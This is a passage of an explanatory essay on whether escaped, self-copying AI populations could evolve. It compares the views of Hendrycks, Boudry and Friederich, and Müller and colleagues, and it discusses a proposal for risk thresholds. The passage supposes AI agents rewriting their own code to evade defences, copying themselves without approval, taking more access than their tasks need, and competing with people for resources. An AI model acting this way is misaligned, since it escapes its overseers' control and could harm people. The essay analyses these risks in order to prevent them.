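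A variant that defenders catch only 70% of the time would leave 1.5 successors and grow. The outcome then depends on whether such a variant appears before the population dies out. About 2,000 copies would exist over those ten generations. If one copy in a million has the necessary change, the chance that it appears is about 0.2%. If one in a thousand has it, the chance is about 86%. Agents that could rewrite their own code to get past a defence would be closer to the second case, so the warning is more serious for them than for a computer worm that changes only its disguise. How early defenders act also matters, because a population of a million copies would have a thousand times as many chances to produce the variant.

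Quillette notes that smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. Boudry supports his forecast of a long arms race by pointing out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This comparison is also limited, because a parasite needs its host, while a self-sufficient AI population might not need people. It could harm them by competing for electricity and computers, much as humans drove many large animals extinct by hunting them and taking their land. Boudry mentions those extinctions as an exception, but thinks that feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems as well as people.

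A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are less hostile to people than wolves, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI system would likewise start with the habits its developers gave it. How long those habits lasted would depend on whether they helped or hindered copying, and on how accurately the system copied itself.

### What each side accepts as decisive

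| | When selection would produce dangerous AI | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | When competition overrides what developers want, even if people still choose the systems | Well-designed motives, limits on what agents may do, and institutions that make developers cooperate |
| Boudry and Friederich | When AI systems reproduce without human supervision and compete for many generations | People who keep control of reproduction and select for traits they want |
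| Müller and colleagues | When AI systems copy themselves with heritable differences in an open environment | Complete central control over copying, and checks on what variants inherit |

All of them would regard unsupervised reproduction as dangerous. They disagree about the stage before that, when people still choose but have to compete. Boudry and Friederich count this as control, and Hendrycks largely doesn't. The case of the hens suggests that, rather than asking who is choosing, it is more useful to ask whether the trait would still be common if the choosers could see it and their rivals had to reject it too. If not, better measurement or a common rule could remove it. If customers wanted it anyway, rules would also have to overcome that demand.

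Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, ask for a way to measure how close a system is to evolving by itself. They propose checking five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist and pass to successors, whether it has ways to vary, whether something selects among the variants, and whether it can use things like browsers and cloud computing. A commercial coding agent that remembers past work and can edit its own instructions may already have most of these. It usually cannot start and pay for new agents without approval, and this ability is also what separates feral from domesticated AI.

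The list counts both market success and evading control as selection pressures, so it doesn't distinguish selection by people from blind selection. But Rana and Singh also want developers to record each agent's lineage, including its prompts, memory, tools and merged models. If developers also recorded how many copies of each version were running and how often each version took more access than its task needed, anyone with the records could calculate whether selection was making this habit more common, and whether retraining was removing it fast enough to compensate.
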